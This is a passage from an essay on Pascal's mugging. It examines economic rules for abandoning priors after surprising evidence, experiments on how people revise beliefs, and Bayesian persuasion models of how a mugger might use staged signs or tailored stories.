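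The pilot's case is the hardest. She has read the dials correctly, but the philosopher David Christensen has stressed that even someone who reasons perfectly can receive misleading evidence that she does not. If the pilot dismisses ground control's warning, she is relying on a competence she has good reason to doubt, but if she heeds it, she departs from the prior she rightly held on the ground.

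## Rules for changing priors, and how people do it

Yudkowsky would reconsider his prior after seeing an event that was almost impossible under it. He does not specify how improbable the event must be, or how to choose a new prior. Some economists have written rules that specify both, and others have run experiments to see how people respond to unexpected events.

### A list of priors and a threshold

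Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes an investor who forecasts returns with an economic model. In normal times she conditionalizes. When a financial crisis occurs that was extremely unlikely under her model, she begins to suspect that the model was wrong from the start. Ortoleva calls his rule for such cases the hypothesis testing model, because the investor treats her prior as a statistician treats a hypothesis, rejecting it if what happened was too improbable under it.

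The agent has a list of candidate priors and weights each by how plausible she finds it. The weights add up to 1, and Ortoleva calls them a prior over priors. The agent also has a threshold, ε, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

1. Before any evidence arrives, she adopts the candidate with the greatest weight and ignores the others.
2. When she learns E, she looks up the probability that her adopted prior gave to E. If it is above ε, she conditionalizes as usual.
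3. If it is ε or less, she returns to the list, multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to E, and adopts the one with the highest product.
4. She conditionalizes the newly adopted prior on E.

Suppose Pascal has two candidate priors. He gives 99% weight to a sceptical prior, which assigns the mugger's powers a credence of 10⁻¹⁵, and 1% to a generous one, which assigns them a credence of one in a million. Under both priors, an Operator always opens the sky, and Pascal otherwise sees it open one time in a billion. His threshold is one in a million.

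He starts with the sceptical prior, which gives the gap in the sky a probability of about 10⁻⁹. That is below his threshold, so when the sky opens he returns to the list:

- sceptical prior: 0.99 × 10⁻⁹, or about 10⁻⁹
- generous prior: 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸

The generous prior wins. Conditionalizing it on the gap gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the mugger's powers.

A Bayesian with the same doubts would average the two priors according to their weights and conditionalize the mixture. Her credence in the powers would rise from about 10⁻⁸ to 91%. Her final credence would be fairly close to Pascal's, but her initial credence would be ten million times his. If the mugger had offered 10¹² happy days before opening the sky, and she and Pascal had each given him a one-in-ten chance of being honest, the offer would have been worth 1,000 utils to her and a ten-thousandth of a util to Pascal.

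This gives Yudkowsky a partial answer to the complaint that anyone who would abandon a tiny credence so readily never really held it. Pascal acts on 10⁻¹⁵ because the generous prior doesn't affect his choices until something surprising happens. One could still say that his ur-prior never changes, if it consists of the list, weights and threshold together.

In the Bayesian's calculation, the gap raises the weight of the generous prior from 1% to 91%. If Pascal makes a mistake, it is treating the 91% as 100%. How much this matters depends on the weights.

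| Weight on the generous prior | Credence in the powers after the gap, Ortoleva's rule | Credence after the gap, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 900 | 99.9% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,100 | 1 in a million | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 9% |

Between the two middle rows, the Bayesian's answer barely changes, while Pascal's drops from near certainty to one in a million. Nobody can estimate their own fallibility precisely enough to know which of those rows applies to them.

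Ortoleva presents the rule as a form of bounded rationality and suggests several reasons for using one prior at a time. Working out what every model predicts takes effort, and people tend to neglect unlikely possibilities and like simplicity. Simple theories may even predict better, since elaborate ones can fit noise in the data. These are good reasons for the investor to ignore the alternatives in normal times, but weaker reasons for choosing a single prior after a surprise. By then she has already worked out how well each candidate predicted the event, so averaging them would take little more effort.

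### Plans that do not survive the surprise

The agent gives up what economists call dynamic consistency. This condition requires that if two plans differ only in what happens when E is true, learning E does not change which of them she prefers. Given some standard assumptions about choice, an agent who meets this condition must conditionalize.

Pascal fails to meet it. Suppose the mugger will offer him 1,000 happy days for his wallet. In the morning, Pascal considers a plan to pay only if the sky opens. On his sceptical prior, the plan has an expected benefit of 10⁻¹³ utils and an expected cost of 10⁻⁹, so he rejects it. After the sky opens, he has adopted the generous prior. His credence that the mugger will deliver is now about one in ten, which makes the offer worth about 100 utils, so he pays. Yet he has learned only that the condition in his plan came true. A bookmaker who knew he would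 change his mind in this way could exploit him.

Ortoleva replaces dynamic consistency with a condition he calls dynamic coherence, which restricts beliefs that form a circle. Suppose that if Pascal learned the mugger was an Operator, he would be certain the mugger was immortal. If he learned the mugger was immortal, he would be certain the mugger was very old, and if he learned the mugger was very old, he would be certain the mugger was an Operator. Dynamic coherence requires Pascal to end up with the same beliefs whichever of the three he learns. Ortoleva proves that, given the same standard assumptions, an agent meets this condition exactly when she behaves as if she were following his rule with some list, weights and threshold.

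In return, the agent can update after any possible event, including one with a credence of 0, where conditionalization is undefined. Ortoleva requires every possible event to have a positive probability under at least one candidate on the list, so the agent can always find a prior to adopt in step 3. If ε is 0, she changes her prior only after events to which she gave a credence of 0, and is otherwise dynamically consistent.

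A threshold above 0 can also help where Popper's conditional credences cannot. Suppose Pascal's sceptical prior had given Operators a credence of exactly 0 and the gap a credence of one in a billion, because he might hallucinate it. The gap was possible on that prior, so conditionalizing on it leaves Operators at 0. Under Ortoleva's rule, the gap is improbable enough that Pascal goes back to the list and adopts the generous prior.

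### Changing only after the impossible

A more conservative rule is to keep the current prior unless it gives the evidence zero probability. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, propose that the agent rank her priors in advance. When an event occurs, she takes the highest-ranked prior that gives it positive probability and conditionalizes that prior on the event.

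In their example, a woman is certain that a coin will land heads or tails. Her second prior allows only for the coin to land on its edge, with probability 7/8 for the thicker part of the edge and 1/8 for a part that has worn thin. Her third prior has the coin landing on one of two marked spots. If she learns that it did not land on a face, she moves to the second prior. If she learns that it did not land on the thicker part of the edge either, she becomes certain that it landed on the thin part. She still rules out the marked spots, because they were more surprising than any part of the edge.

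Dominiak and colleagues prove that this rule is equivalent to the conditional probability systems that the game theorist Roger Myerson introduced in 1986, which treat conditional credences as basic, as Popper did. They also prove that it is a special case of Ortoleva's rule, with ε set to 0. The converse is false, as the coin example shows. Suppose an agent who follows Ortoleva's rule gives the three priors weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

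| What she learns | Weight × probability, edges | Weight × probability, marked spots | Her credence in the thin edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin missed both faces | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| It missed both faces and the thicker edge | 1/24 | 1/6 | 0 |

Ruling out the thicker edge should have made the thin one more probable. Instead, it makes her doubt her whole prior about edges, so she abandons the thin edge too. A fixed ranking prevents her from abandoning the thin edge for this reason.

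The ranking doesn't help Pascal in the alley, however. He gave the burning sky a probability of one in a billion, not 0, so he conditionalizes. Dominiak and colleagues also describe a version with a positive threshold, which would let him move down the ranking, but he would again lose dynamic consistency.

### A hundred heads in a row

Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, asks how serious that inconsistency is. In the paper's example, a man is certain he is watching independent tosses of a fair coin, and it lands heads 100 times in a row. If he conditionalizes, he must still think the next toss is as likely to be tails as heads, which is absurd.

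He could have allowed from the start that the coin might be biased. After 100 heads he would then be nearly sure of another. But if the coin had alternated between heads and tails 50 times, he would have become more and more confident that it was fair and the tosses independent, although anyone could see the pattern. He could have allowed for alternation too, but there would always be other patterns he had not allowed for. Weinstein compares requiring him to foresee them all to making a chess player choose every reply to every possible game before moving a pawn.

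The man may therefore prefer to hold his model provisionally and replace it if something suspicious happens. Weinstein proves that if he rarely does so, a bookmaker can be sure of winning only a little from him. Let α be the probability, on his original model, that he will ever abandon it, and let M be the most he can lose in total on bets he makes after abandoning it. Then no series of bets can guarantee him a loss greater than α × M. If he thinks there is a 5% chance that he will ever change models, and he risks no more than $100 in total afterwards, a bookmaker can be sure of winning at most $5.

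Under his original model, the bets he accepts before any change have an expected value of at least 0. The bets he accepts after a change can lose him at most M, and he gets to make them with probability α. His expected loss is therefore at most α × M. A guaranteed loss can't be larger than the expected loss, which proves that it is also at most α × M.

If Pascal would change his prior only after seeing something with a probability of one in a billion, and would then risk only his wallet, his inconsistency exposes him to a sure loss of at most a billionth of the wallet's value. The revision may still be unwise, because Weinstein's limit does not apply to losses that come from being wrong. If the mugger is a fraud with a projector, Pascal loses the whole wallet.

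The limit also depends on α being small, which is easy to misjudge. Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. If someone treats any sequence that improbable as a reason to find a new model, he is certain to find one, so α is 1 and the theorem does not protect him. Statisticians have the same problem when they test many hypotheses and report whichever one passes.

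Weinstein makes this objection to Ortoleva's threshold, which applies to the probability of the event itself. Someone who thinks a coin is fair and has a threshold of one in a million will go back to her list after any 20 tosses, since each possible sequence has a probability just below that. She may well choose the fair coin hypothesis again, but if her list includes a suitable rival for every sequence, she is certain to abandon that hypothesis. Weinstein adds that Ortoleva's theorem allows a threshold arbitrarily close to 1 and weights that fit almost any pattern of reactions, so it barely restricts how people change their minds.

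To keep α small, the man has to decide what would count as surprising before he sees it, but he need not do so at the beginning. Suppose the first ten tosses are heads and he starts to suspect a two-headed coin. He decides to abandon his model if the next ten are also heads, which has a probability of 1/1,024 if the coin is fair. The first ten heads do not count towards the test. Later he may suspect some other pattern and set another test. Weinstein proves that his overall chance of abandoning a sound model is at most α if the probabilities of the surprising results under that model, each calculated when he sets the test, can never add up to more than α. With a limit of 5%, he can set up to 51 tests like this one.

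Yudkowsky similarly restricted revision to claims one could have written down in advance. Pascal did not write down "burning gap in the sky" before he entered the alley. Under Weinstein's scheme, he should treat the gap like the first ten heads, as a reason to name a further sign that would change his prior and then wait for it.

### Balls nobody expected

People rarely plan their changes of mind so carefully. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) tested what people do when they discover a possibility they had not considered. The rule of reverse Bayesianism predicts that they will keep the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same ratio, as Pascal kept hallucination and projector at 3 to 2 when he thought of the meteor.

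In the first experiment, 344 students in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. They estimated the proportion of each kind. The experimenters then revealed a hidden urn of 15 balls, all worth 15 tokens or all worth 375, and added the balls to the original urn. The students estimated the proportions again. Since the experimenters removed no balls, the ratio between the students' estimates for the two original kinds should have stayed the same.

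The ratio changed little on average. In the four groups, the mean moved by between 0.007 and 0.039, when the true ratio was 0.67. But Becker and colleagues count only 68 students who kept exactly the same ratio. The others moved it up or down, and their changes largely cancelled out. In one group of 100, 61 students moved it in one direction and 29 in the other, a difference too large to be put down to chance.

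Almost no one left any probability for unknown kinds of ball. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 students gave estimates that added up to exactly 1. They included 182 of the 193 who did not know how many kinds the urn already held and had been warned that the experimenters might add new ones. Some philosophers recommend including a catch-all hypothesis, but few of these students left room for one unprompted.

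In a second experiment, which measured the catch-all directly, 174 students at Warwick Business School made 30 draws from each of four virtual urns. After every draw they estimated how likely each colour was, including "any other". When a new colour appeared, they again kept the ratios between familiar colours roughly constant. They were less consistent about the new colour itself, because their credence in it and in further new colours added up to more than they had previously given to "any other". Their credence in unseen colours fell as they went on drawing, but after the last draw about a third still expected a new colour.

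These urns make reverse Bayesianism easy to defend, because the old balls were still there in the same numbers. In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) added a situation in which a new regime might have replaced the old one entirely. Participants eventually gave up their old model and adopted a completely different one. It may therefore be sensible to keep the old ratios when a surprise adds something to the old world, and to start afresh when it shows that the old world has gone, but Pascal cannot tell from a burning sky which of these has happened.

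Some people also raise a credence from 0, which conditionalization forbids. In a crime-solving test, *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (2017) found that participants went from a credence of 0 to high confidence in a single step in 20% of cases. These participants may have changed their priors in the way that Dominiak and colleagues describe. But a person who writes 0 beside a suspect's name may mean only that she has no reason to suspect him yet, in which case her real credence was never 0.

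### Picking the model that fits

Ortoleva's agent keeps one model and discards the rest, even when another is nearly as probable. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) tested whether people do this. The experimenters chose one of two models at random and used it to generate a signal. Participants saw the signal and estimated the probability of a hidden state. The experimenters also told them what a Bayesian would conclude if she knew the first model was right, and what she would conclude if she knew the second was, so participants only had to decide how much weight to give each model.

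A simplified version shows how the possible answers differ. A box is equally likely to be type A or type B, and a fair coin decides which of two machines draws a ball from it. The first machine draws red 90% of the time from A and 60% from B. The second draws red 10% of the time from A and 40% from B. All other draws are blue.

If the ball is red, the first machine fits better, since it draws red 75% of the time overall and the second only 25%. Given red, the first machine implies a 60% chance of A and the second a 20% chance. If the ball is blue, the second machine fits better, and the two machines' figures are swapped. The last column gives the share of answers in Aina and Schneider's own tasks that followed each rule.

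| Rule | Credence in A after either colour | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the model that fits better | 60% | about 33% |
| Use only the model that fits worse | 20% | 12% |
| Weight the models as before the draw | 40% | 18% |
| Weight the models by how well they fit (Bayes) | 50% | 8% |

The most common rule raises the credence in A whatever colour appears. Someone who conditionalizes can never expect this, because her prior must equal the average of her possible posteriors. Aina and Schneider asked some participants about both possible signals from the same pair of models, and in half of these cases their credences moved in the same direction whichever signal they considered, a pattern that anyone who can supply the models can exploit.

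Each participant did seven tasks, and more than 40% used the same rule in all of them. Choosing the better-fitting model remained the most common rule when participants had to uncover the predictions themselves, when the two models pointed in the same direction, and even when the experimenters offered the correct Bayesian answer as the prediction of a third model. Aina and Schneider think most of those who used the worse-fitting model were trying to choose the better one but misidentified it.

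This is good evidence for the third step of Ortoleva's rule, in which the agent picks a single winner, but it isn't evidence for his threshold, because people also picked winners after ordinary signals.

Popularity doesn't make a rule rational either. Aina and Schneider's participants had a complete list of models and, in the main study, knew how likely each was to be the right one. With that information, Bayes' rule gives the correct answer, so the third of answers that used only the better-fitting model were mistakes. The mistake can be small. In the example with the boxes, a credence of 60% has an expected accuracy of 0.74 on Beddor's measure, compared with 0.75 for the Bayesian's 50%, and someone in a hurry might reasonably accept that. But for a Pascal who gives his generous prior a weight of 1 in 1,100, the same shortcut gives a credence of one in a million instead of 48%.

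Unlike the participants, Pascal does not have the list of models or know how often each is right, so he cannot look up the Bayesian answer and compare it with his own. The participants also reported probabilities in roughly whole percentages, so we can learn little from their answers about how anyone handles a credence of 10⁻¹⁶.

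## Evidence that comes from the mugger and his helpers

In Aina and Schneider's experiment, a random process with known settings produced each signal, and nobody gained from what the participants concluded. Pascal's evidence comes from a man who wants Pascal's wallet and can influence what Pascal sees. To judge a sign, Pascal has to consider what a liar could and would show him.

### What a claim is worth

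Hearing a claim, like seeing a sign, can multiply a credence by at most 1 divided by the probability of hearing it. *Pascal’s mugging and Bayes* applies this limit to the mugger's request. If Pascal attends so many philosophical events that he had a 1 in 100 chance of hearing the request, then hearing it can multiply his credence by at most 100. If only one person in the world had ever thought of the trick, the factor could reach a few billion.

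The mugger can name a large number as easily as a small one. A reader of Yudkowsky's original post pointed out that even a mugger with real powers has a reason to exaggerate them tenfold or a hundredfold and ask for ten dollars instead of five. The size of the promise is therefore hardly evidence of anything.

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue that the mugger's speech counts against him. Someone who could grant quadrillions of happy days would hardly need a wallet, so asking for one suggests that he has no such powers. They are right about the request, but the mugger also claims to be an Operator, which very few ordinary people do. Suppose one ordinary stranger in 10 million makes this claim, and one real Operator in 1,000 does. The claim then favours the mugger by 10,000 to 1. Suppose also that, of those who make the claim, half of the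 impostors ask for money but only one real Operator in 10,000 does. The request then counts against him by 5,000 to 1, so the whole speech doubles his odds of being an Operator. With slightly different figures it would lower them, and nobody knows the right figures.

### Why the sky is worth more

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz would refuse the mugger before the sky opens and pay him afterwards. Even under the burning sky, he thinks he is more likely to be dreaming, hypnotized or mad than to be talking to a Matrix Lord. But a liar no longer has a good reason to be there. Telling a story is free, so a liar might do it for five dollars. Opening the sky surely costs more than that, however the mugger does it, and anyone who can do it has easier ways to make money.

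How much this helps depends on how often the mugger can reuse his equipment. A projector that costs 1,000 livres loses money if it wins him only one wallet containing 10 livres, but it makes a profit from the 101st such wallet onwards. The argument also applies only to deliberate fraud, since Pascal could hallucinate the evidence without any equipment. Even if the mugger has no reason to lie for five dollars, he may have no reason to keep his promise. Mowshowitz admits that a Matrix Lord might be lying to win a bet with another Matrix Lord.

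### A reputation for paying

Mowshowitz also argues against paying for bare claims, because anyone known to pay for stories about other dimensions will hear more of them. Muggers carry guns because people hand over money to muggers with guns, and if people also paid muggers who pointed bananas at them, muggers would carry bananas. Mowshowitz therefore recommends choosing a general rule that treats promises of 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑↑3 lives alike when the only support for either number is somebody's word. If we can check the numbers, as when a project might save 2,000 birds or 20,000, we should care about the difference.

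The obvious objection is that a tiny chance of a vast benefit still outweighs the cost of attracting frauds. Suppose Pascal pays everyone who asks. Let g be the number of honest muggers he can expect to meet, N the number of happy days each would give him, f the number of impostors, and c the value of what he gives each one. His policy is worth roughly:

gN − fc

A reputation for paying increases f, which makes any particular mugger less likely to be honest, but it doesn't reduce gN. The impostors also can't take more than Pascal owns. If he owns the equivalent of a million wallets and g is 10⁻¹⁶, a promise of more than 10²² days appears to justify the risk of ruin. One of Mowshowitz's readers added that people don't make such offers in real life, so the impostors may never come.

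But if Pascal gives all his money to impostors, he cannot pay an honest Operator who comes later. Suppose he can afford 100 payments in his life and his reputation attracts 10,000 impostors. An honest Operator who arrives at a random point among them has about a 1% chance of finding him with money left. If he instead pays only those who give a sign that is hard to fake, he will still have money. This stricter rule does better if more than 1% of honest Operators would give such a sign. The number of days they offer doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies the benefit of both rules equally.

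That version of the argument still holds despite the objection, but it doesn't show that Pascal should refuse everyone else. He could set aside some money for muggers with good evidence and give the rest to muggers with none. Mowshowitz's case against this depends on his having chosen his rule before he heard the claim, when he gave honest muggers almost no weight.

### Three kinds of help

The mugger may have helpers. Kamenica (2019), in a review of research on persuasion, distinguishes three ways to influence what people do: changing their incentives, making an outcome easier to achieve, and giving them information. The mugger could have a helper for each, although the information may be false.

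| Helper | What he does | What changes in Pascal's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Stager | Fakes signs for a mugger who has no powers | The probability of the signs if the claim is false |
| Supplier | Can provide the happy days | The probability that the claim is true |
| Enforcer | Harms Pascal if he refuses | The value of refusing |

Stagers and suppliers affect only Pascal's credences, leaving him with the same two options and the same possible results. An enforcer changes the decision problem, because refusing can now have a worse result. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a man at the end of the alley will kill Pascal if he refuses, and that Pascal would otherwise live another 20,000 days, each worth 1 util. Refusing loses him 20 utils in expectation, while the wallet is worth 1. Pascal should hand it over, even if he believes nothing the mugger says about the Seventh Dimension.

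A mugger who only says that he has an enforcer is giving Pascal another claim to assess. The reader who wrote about exaggeration also imagined two muggers approaching someone at once. One carries a homemade single-shot pistol. The other is unarmed, but says he is a close friend of a professional sniper, who is probably watching. The victim can see the pistol, but he has to judge how likely the claim about the sniper is to be true. Yudkowsky's first mugger, who threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, is like the unarmed mugger.

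Hiller and Hasan give the mugger a supplier, called his Boss. Pascal puts the probability of receiving x promised days at 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), and the probability that the mugger will promise exactly x days at 1 in 2ˣ. The expected value of the offer is then about two billionths of a day. The mugger reveals that whenever he promises x days, his Boss has 2ˣ colleagues silently promising the same. If each of them is as likely to deliver as he is, the factor of 2ˣ cancels Pascal's probability for the promise, and the expected number of days becomes infinite. It remains infinite even when divided by 10¹⁸ to allow for doubts about the colleagues. When Pascal responds with a much steeper function, the mugger complains that Pascal is making it up as he goes along.

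Pascal would do better to keep his original function and apply it to the total number of days on offer. If he thought larger benefits less likely, that doubt should apply to the total, however many people are promising it. The colleagues offer x × 2ˣ days in total, and by his own function any total is worth less than a millionth of a day. Suppliers can help the mugger by making delivery more likely, but dividing the promise among them does not help him.

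### Two signs and a stager

Suppose Pascal's prior odds that the mugger has powers are 1 to 10¹². The mugger produces two signs. A genuine Operator would certainly produce both, and each would otherwise occur by chance one time in a million.

| | Odds after one sign | Odds after both |
|---|---|---|
| The signs are independent | 1 to 10⁶ | 1 to 1 |
| There is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a stager who can fake both | about 1 to 10⁸ | about 1 to 10⁸ |

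If the mugger is lying and no one could have staged the signs, the probability of seeing both is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹², which exactly offsets the prior. If someone could have staged them, the probability rises to about 10⁻⁴, because a fake is much more likely than a coincidence. The likelihood ratio is then only 10,000 to 1.

As with a hallucination, the second sign adds almost nothing, because after the first sign, Pascal is already 99% sure that a stager is at work. A third sign that a stager could manage only one time in 1,000 would improve the odds to about 1 to 10⁵. The mugger could also let Pascal choose the sign on the spot, since a stager who has prepared a fire in the sky may not have prepared snow.

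If Pascal learned from a reliable source that a supplier, someone who can grant happy days, does sometimes help muggers, he might raise his prior odds a thousandfold, to 1 to 10⁹. Even if there might be a stager, the two signs would then raise the odds to about 1 to 10⁵. An enforcer would not change any of these odds.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a similar problem in economics. A central bank publishes a report, but with some probability a political leader has secretly replaced it with a message of her choice. A firm has to decide how much to invest without knowing which one it is reading. If the chance of interference were 1 in 10,000, a firm that thought good and bad times about equally likely could mostly ignore it. Pascal can't ignore the chance of interference, because he thinks a stager is 100 million times more likely than an Operator.

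Yet the possibility of a stager does little to protect Pascal from the mugger. If Pascal gives an Operator one chance in ten of being honest, then even at odds of 1 to 10⁸, an offer of 10¹⁸ days is worth a billion utils. He should be nearly certain that he is watching a trick, but under expected utility theory he should still pay.

Sometimes a mugger can use a natural event instead of staging one. In 1504 Christopher Columbus was stranded in Jamaica, and the islanders had stopped feeding his crew. He knew from an almanac that a lunar eclipse was coming, so he told them that God was angry and would darken the moon. When it darkened, they brought food again. A patient mugger doesn't need an almanac. Suppose a bright meteor crosses the sky above the alley one night in 1,000, and he waits there every night, shouting "Behold!" only when he sees one. A meteor then accompanies every shout, though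 his victim may think he has witnessed a one-in-a-thousand coincidence.

### Many muggers

Mowshowitz suggests that if the mugger may appeal to improbable benefits in other worlds, his victim may too. Hiller and Hasan develop a reply of this kind, modelled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's Wager. In their dialogue, a Mysterious Stranger asks how likely it is that one of the mugger's companions will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days *because* he refused. Pascal sees no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The mugger mentioned only the remote possibility that favours paying, and once Pascal considers both possibilities, they cancel.

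This differs from ignoring every probability below a discounting threshold. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal still counts the small risk that a car journey will make climate change worse. The journey might instead make it better, but that is less likely, so the two possibilities don't cancel. He also steps back from the mugger, because distance makes a blow to the head less likely.

However, as with any finite stakes, the opposite possibilities would have to balance almost exactly. Paying for 10¹⁸ days is worthwhile if the probability of getting them is more than 10⁻¹⁸ higher by paying than by refusing. If both probabilities are near 10⁻¹⁶, they need to agree to within 1%, which is perhaps a reasonable requirement. For an offer of 10³⁰ days, they need to agree to within one part in 10¹⁴. The Stranger concedes that if the totals differ, "maybe he should take your offer".

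Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal should judge the offer from his own position. The true chances may differ, but he has no reason to think that the difference favours paying. This reply is better than it first appears, because if Pascal thinks the difference is as likely to favour refusing as paying, and by the same amounts, its expected value is exactly zero, however much the mugger promises.

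But this works only if he has no evidence either way, and the mugger's promise is evidence. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. Another replied that a man who opens with an outrageous and profitable lie is not a typical person. Hiller and Hasan would agree with the second reader, since they think the request for money counts against the mugger.

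If they are right, Pascal can keep his wallet without an exact balance, as long as he has some assurance that paying is no better than refusing. But if refusing is even slightly better, multiplying that advantage by 3↑↑↑3 makes refusing so valuable that Pascal should give everything he owns to a bodyguard who promises to stop him from paying by mistake. The mugger can then get the money by offering to be the bodyguard.

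The many-muggers reply is most convincing when nobody has made an offer. Hiller and Hasan's mugger suggests that people should hand their wallets to the next person they meet, in case that person is secretly an Operator. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* similarly warns that anyone whose prior is high enough to make a mugger's offer attractive should usually give money to strangers who haven't asked for it. Pascal has no reason to think that giving money to a silent stranger is more likely to bring happy days than keeping it.

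The argument that the possible rewards cancel out is least convincing after the sky has opened. The burning gap makes all sorts of Operators more likely, including any who reward refusal, but Pascal has now met one who says he rewards payment. His credence that this mugger will deliver is 10⁻⁷. To cancel an offer of 10¹⁸ days, the probability of a reward for refusing would have to match that figure to within one part in 10¹¹. Pascal would have to think that an Operator who has just proved his power is almost exactly as likely to do the opposite of what he promised as to keep his promise.

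### Persuading someone with a fixed prior

Economists have studied how far one person can move another's beliefs by choosing the evidence. In the main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if the probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out but must report the result honestly.

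If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of those 60 is then as likely to be guilty as innocent. The judge convicts them all, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

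The prosecutor can't get more than 60, because the judge's expected posterior must equal her prior. In general, if a listener starts with a credence of p and acts when it reaches t, the probability of persuading him is at most p ÷ t. A Pascal who starts at 10⁻¹⁶ and insists on a credence of one half will pay, on average, at most twice in 10¹⁶ encounters. But a Pascal who maximizes expected utility will pay at a much lower credence. If the mugger offers 10¹⁰ days, a credence of 10⁻¹⁰ is enough, and a clever choice of signs could persuade one such Pascal in a million. If the mugger offers 10¹⁶ days, he needs no signs. A fixed prior therefore limits how often the mugger can succeed through evidence, but he can get around that limit by raising his offer.

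Unlike the prosecutor, the mugger could also try ten tricks in private and show Pascal only the one that worked. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) consider a sender who gathers evidence privately and then decides what to disclose to a listener who can verify it. They prove that, under general conditions, she can do as well as a sender who commits in advance. The limit of p ÷ t still holds, because the listener knows that she may be hiding something and updates accordingly.

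That limit is calculated from the listener's own prior, however, and the prior may be wrong. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that the mugger employs a stager, and the mugger does employ one, Pascal will see signs far more often than he expects. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, show that such disagreements are useful to a persuader. If the listener's action depends only on his estimate of some quantity, the persuader can gain for almost every pair of differing priors, even when she could gain nothing under a shared prior.

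### Persuading someone who changes models

A persuader has more ways to influence a listener who may abandon his prior. In *Hide or Surprise?*, Galperti (2015) changes the courtroom example so that a lawyer seeks compensation for a client. The judge tries to award the exact amount of the damage and is certain that it is either $0 or $2,000. The lawyer knows that it could also be $1,000 or $3,000.

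| Damage | Lawyer's prior (correct) | Judge's prior |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 35% | 70% |
| $1,000 | 40% | 0 |
| $2,000 | 15% | 30% |
| $3,000 | 10% | 0 |

If the evidence rules out both of the judge's possibilities, he adopts the lawyer's prior and conditionalizes that on the evidence instead. Ortoleva's rule can produce this behaviour.

The lawyer can exploit the judge's loyalty to his first prior. She designs an investigation that gives the same result for about three quarters of the $1,000 cases and for a tiny share of the $2,000 cases. His first prior rules out $1,000, so he concludes that the damage is $2,000. She can also exploit his readiness to change priors. Another result covers the remaining $1,000 cases and all the $3,000 cases, which makes the two amounts equally likely. This result makes him change priors and award $3,000. Using both methods, she can raise the average award to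 almost $1,800, although the average damage is only $1,000. She could get at most $1,600 on average if she never made him change priors, and at most $1,500 if no result mixed cases his first prior ruled out with cases it allowed.

The mugger can use both methods on Pascal. If Pascal has never heard of projectors, the mugger can project a fire and leave him to explain it with the possibilities he does know. If Pascal will change priors after a sufficiently improbable event, the mugger can try to produce one. The sceptical prior discussed earlier gave Operators a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ and the burning sky a probability of one in a billion. Under that prior, a Pascal who always conditionalizes can reach 99.9% confidence in the mugger's powers in at most about one in 10¹⁵ encounters, while a Pascal who switches to a generous prior when he sees the burning sky reaches it in one in a billion, a million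 times as often.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who offer only a way of interpreting what the listener has already seen. In one example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who thinks that all the companies had the same chance of success, and who began with no idea what it was, should give the sixth a 57% chance. The entrepreneur suggests that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter, which raises the figure to 80%. The investor accepts this story because it fits the record better. The record has a probability of 8.3% if the story is true, compared with 1.7% if the chance of success never changed. He doesn't allow for the entrepreneur having chosen the story after seeing the record.

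This kind of persuasion is limited, because a story can move a credence a long way only if it makes the evidence improbable. If a story raises a credence from p to q, the evidence has a probability of at most p ÷ q under that story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody could convince us that a player is the next LeBron James because he made one free throw. Such players are very rare and successful free throws are common, so the story fits badly.

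This protects Pascal surprisingly well. Suppose he keeps his credence of 10⁻¹⁵ in Operators but will accept whichever account of the burning sky fits best. To raise that credence to one half, the mugger needs a story under which the sight has a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Under Pascal's own explanation, that he is hallucinating or watching a trick, the probability is one in a billion. That fits better, so he keeps his explanation and ends with a credence of one in a million in Operators, as he would by conditionalizing.

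The mugger can overcome this by pointing to details. Suppose the flames could have formed any of 10¹¹ equally likely patterns. Under Pascal's explanation, the exact pattern he saw has a probability of only 10⁻²⁰. The mugger says that this pattern is the seal of the Seventh Dimension, which Operators always use. Under his story, the pattern has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, a hundred thousand times higher, and Pascal becomes almost certain that the mugger is an Operator. A Bayesian would remember that the mugger could have said the same about any other pattern, so she would divide the story's probability by 10¹¹ and keep the probability that he is an Operator at one in a million.

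It is harder to do this in advance. Aina's *Tailored Stories* considers a persuader who offers several interpretations without knowing what the listener will see. The mugger might say that a burning sky would prove his powers, and that an empty sky would show how carefully Operators hide from sceptics. A story that multiplies Pascal's credence by k must give the observed outcome a probability of at most 1/k. But if Pascal always adopts the story that better fits what he sees, the probabilities that the two outcomes get from the stories he would adopt must add up to at least 1. The mugger can therefore double a tiny credence whatever happens, but he cannot more than double it in both cases.

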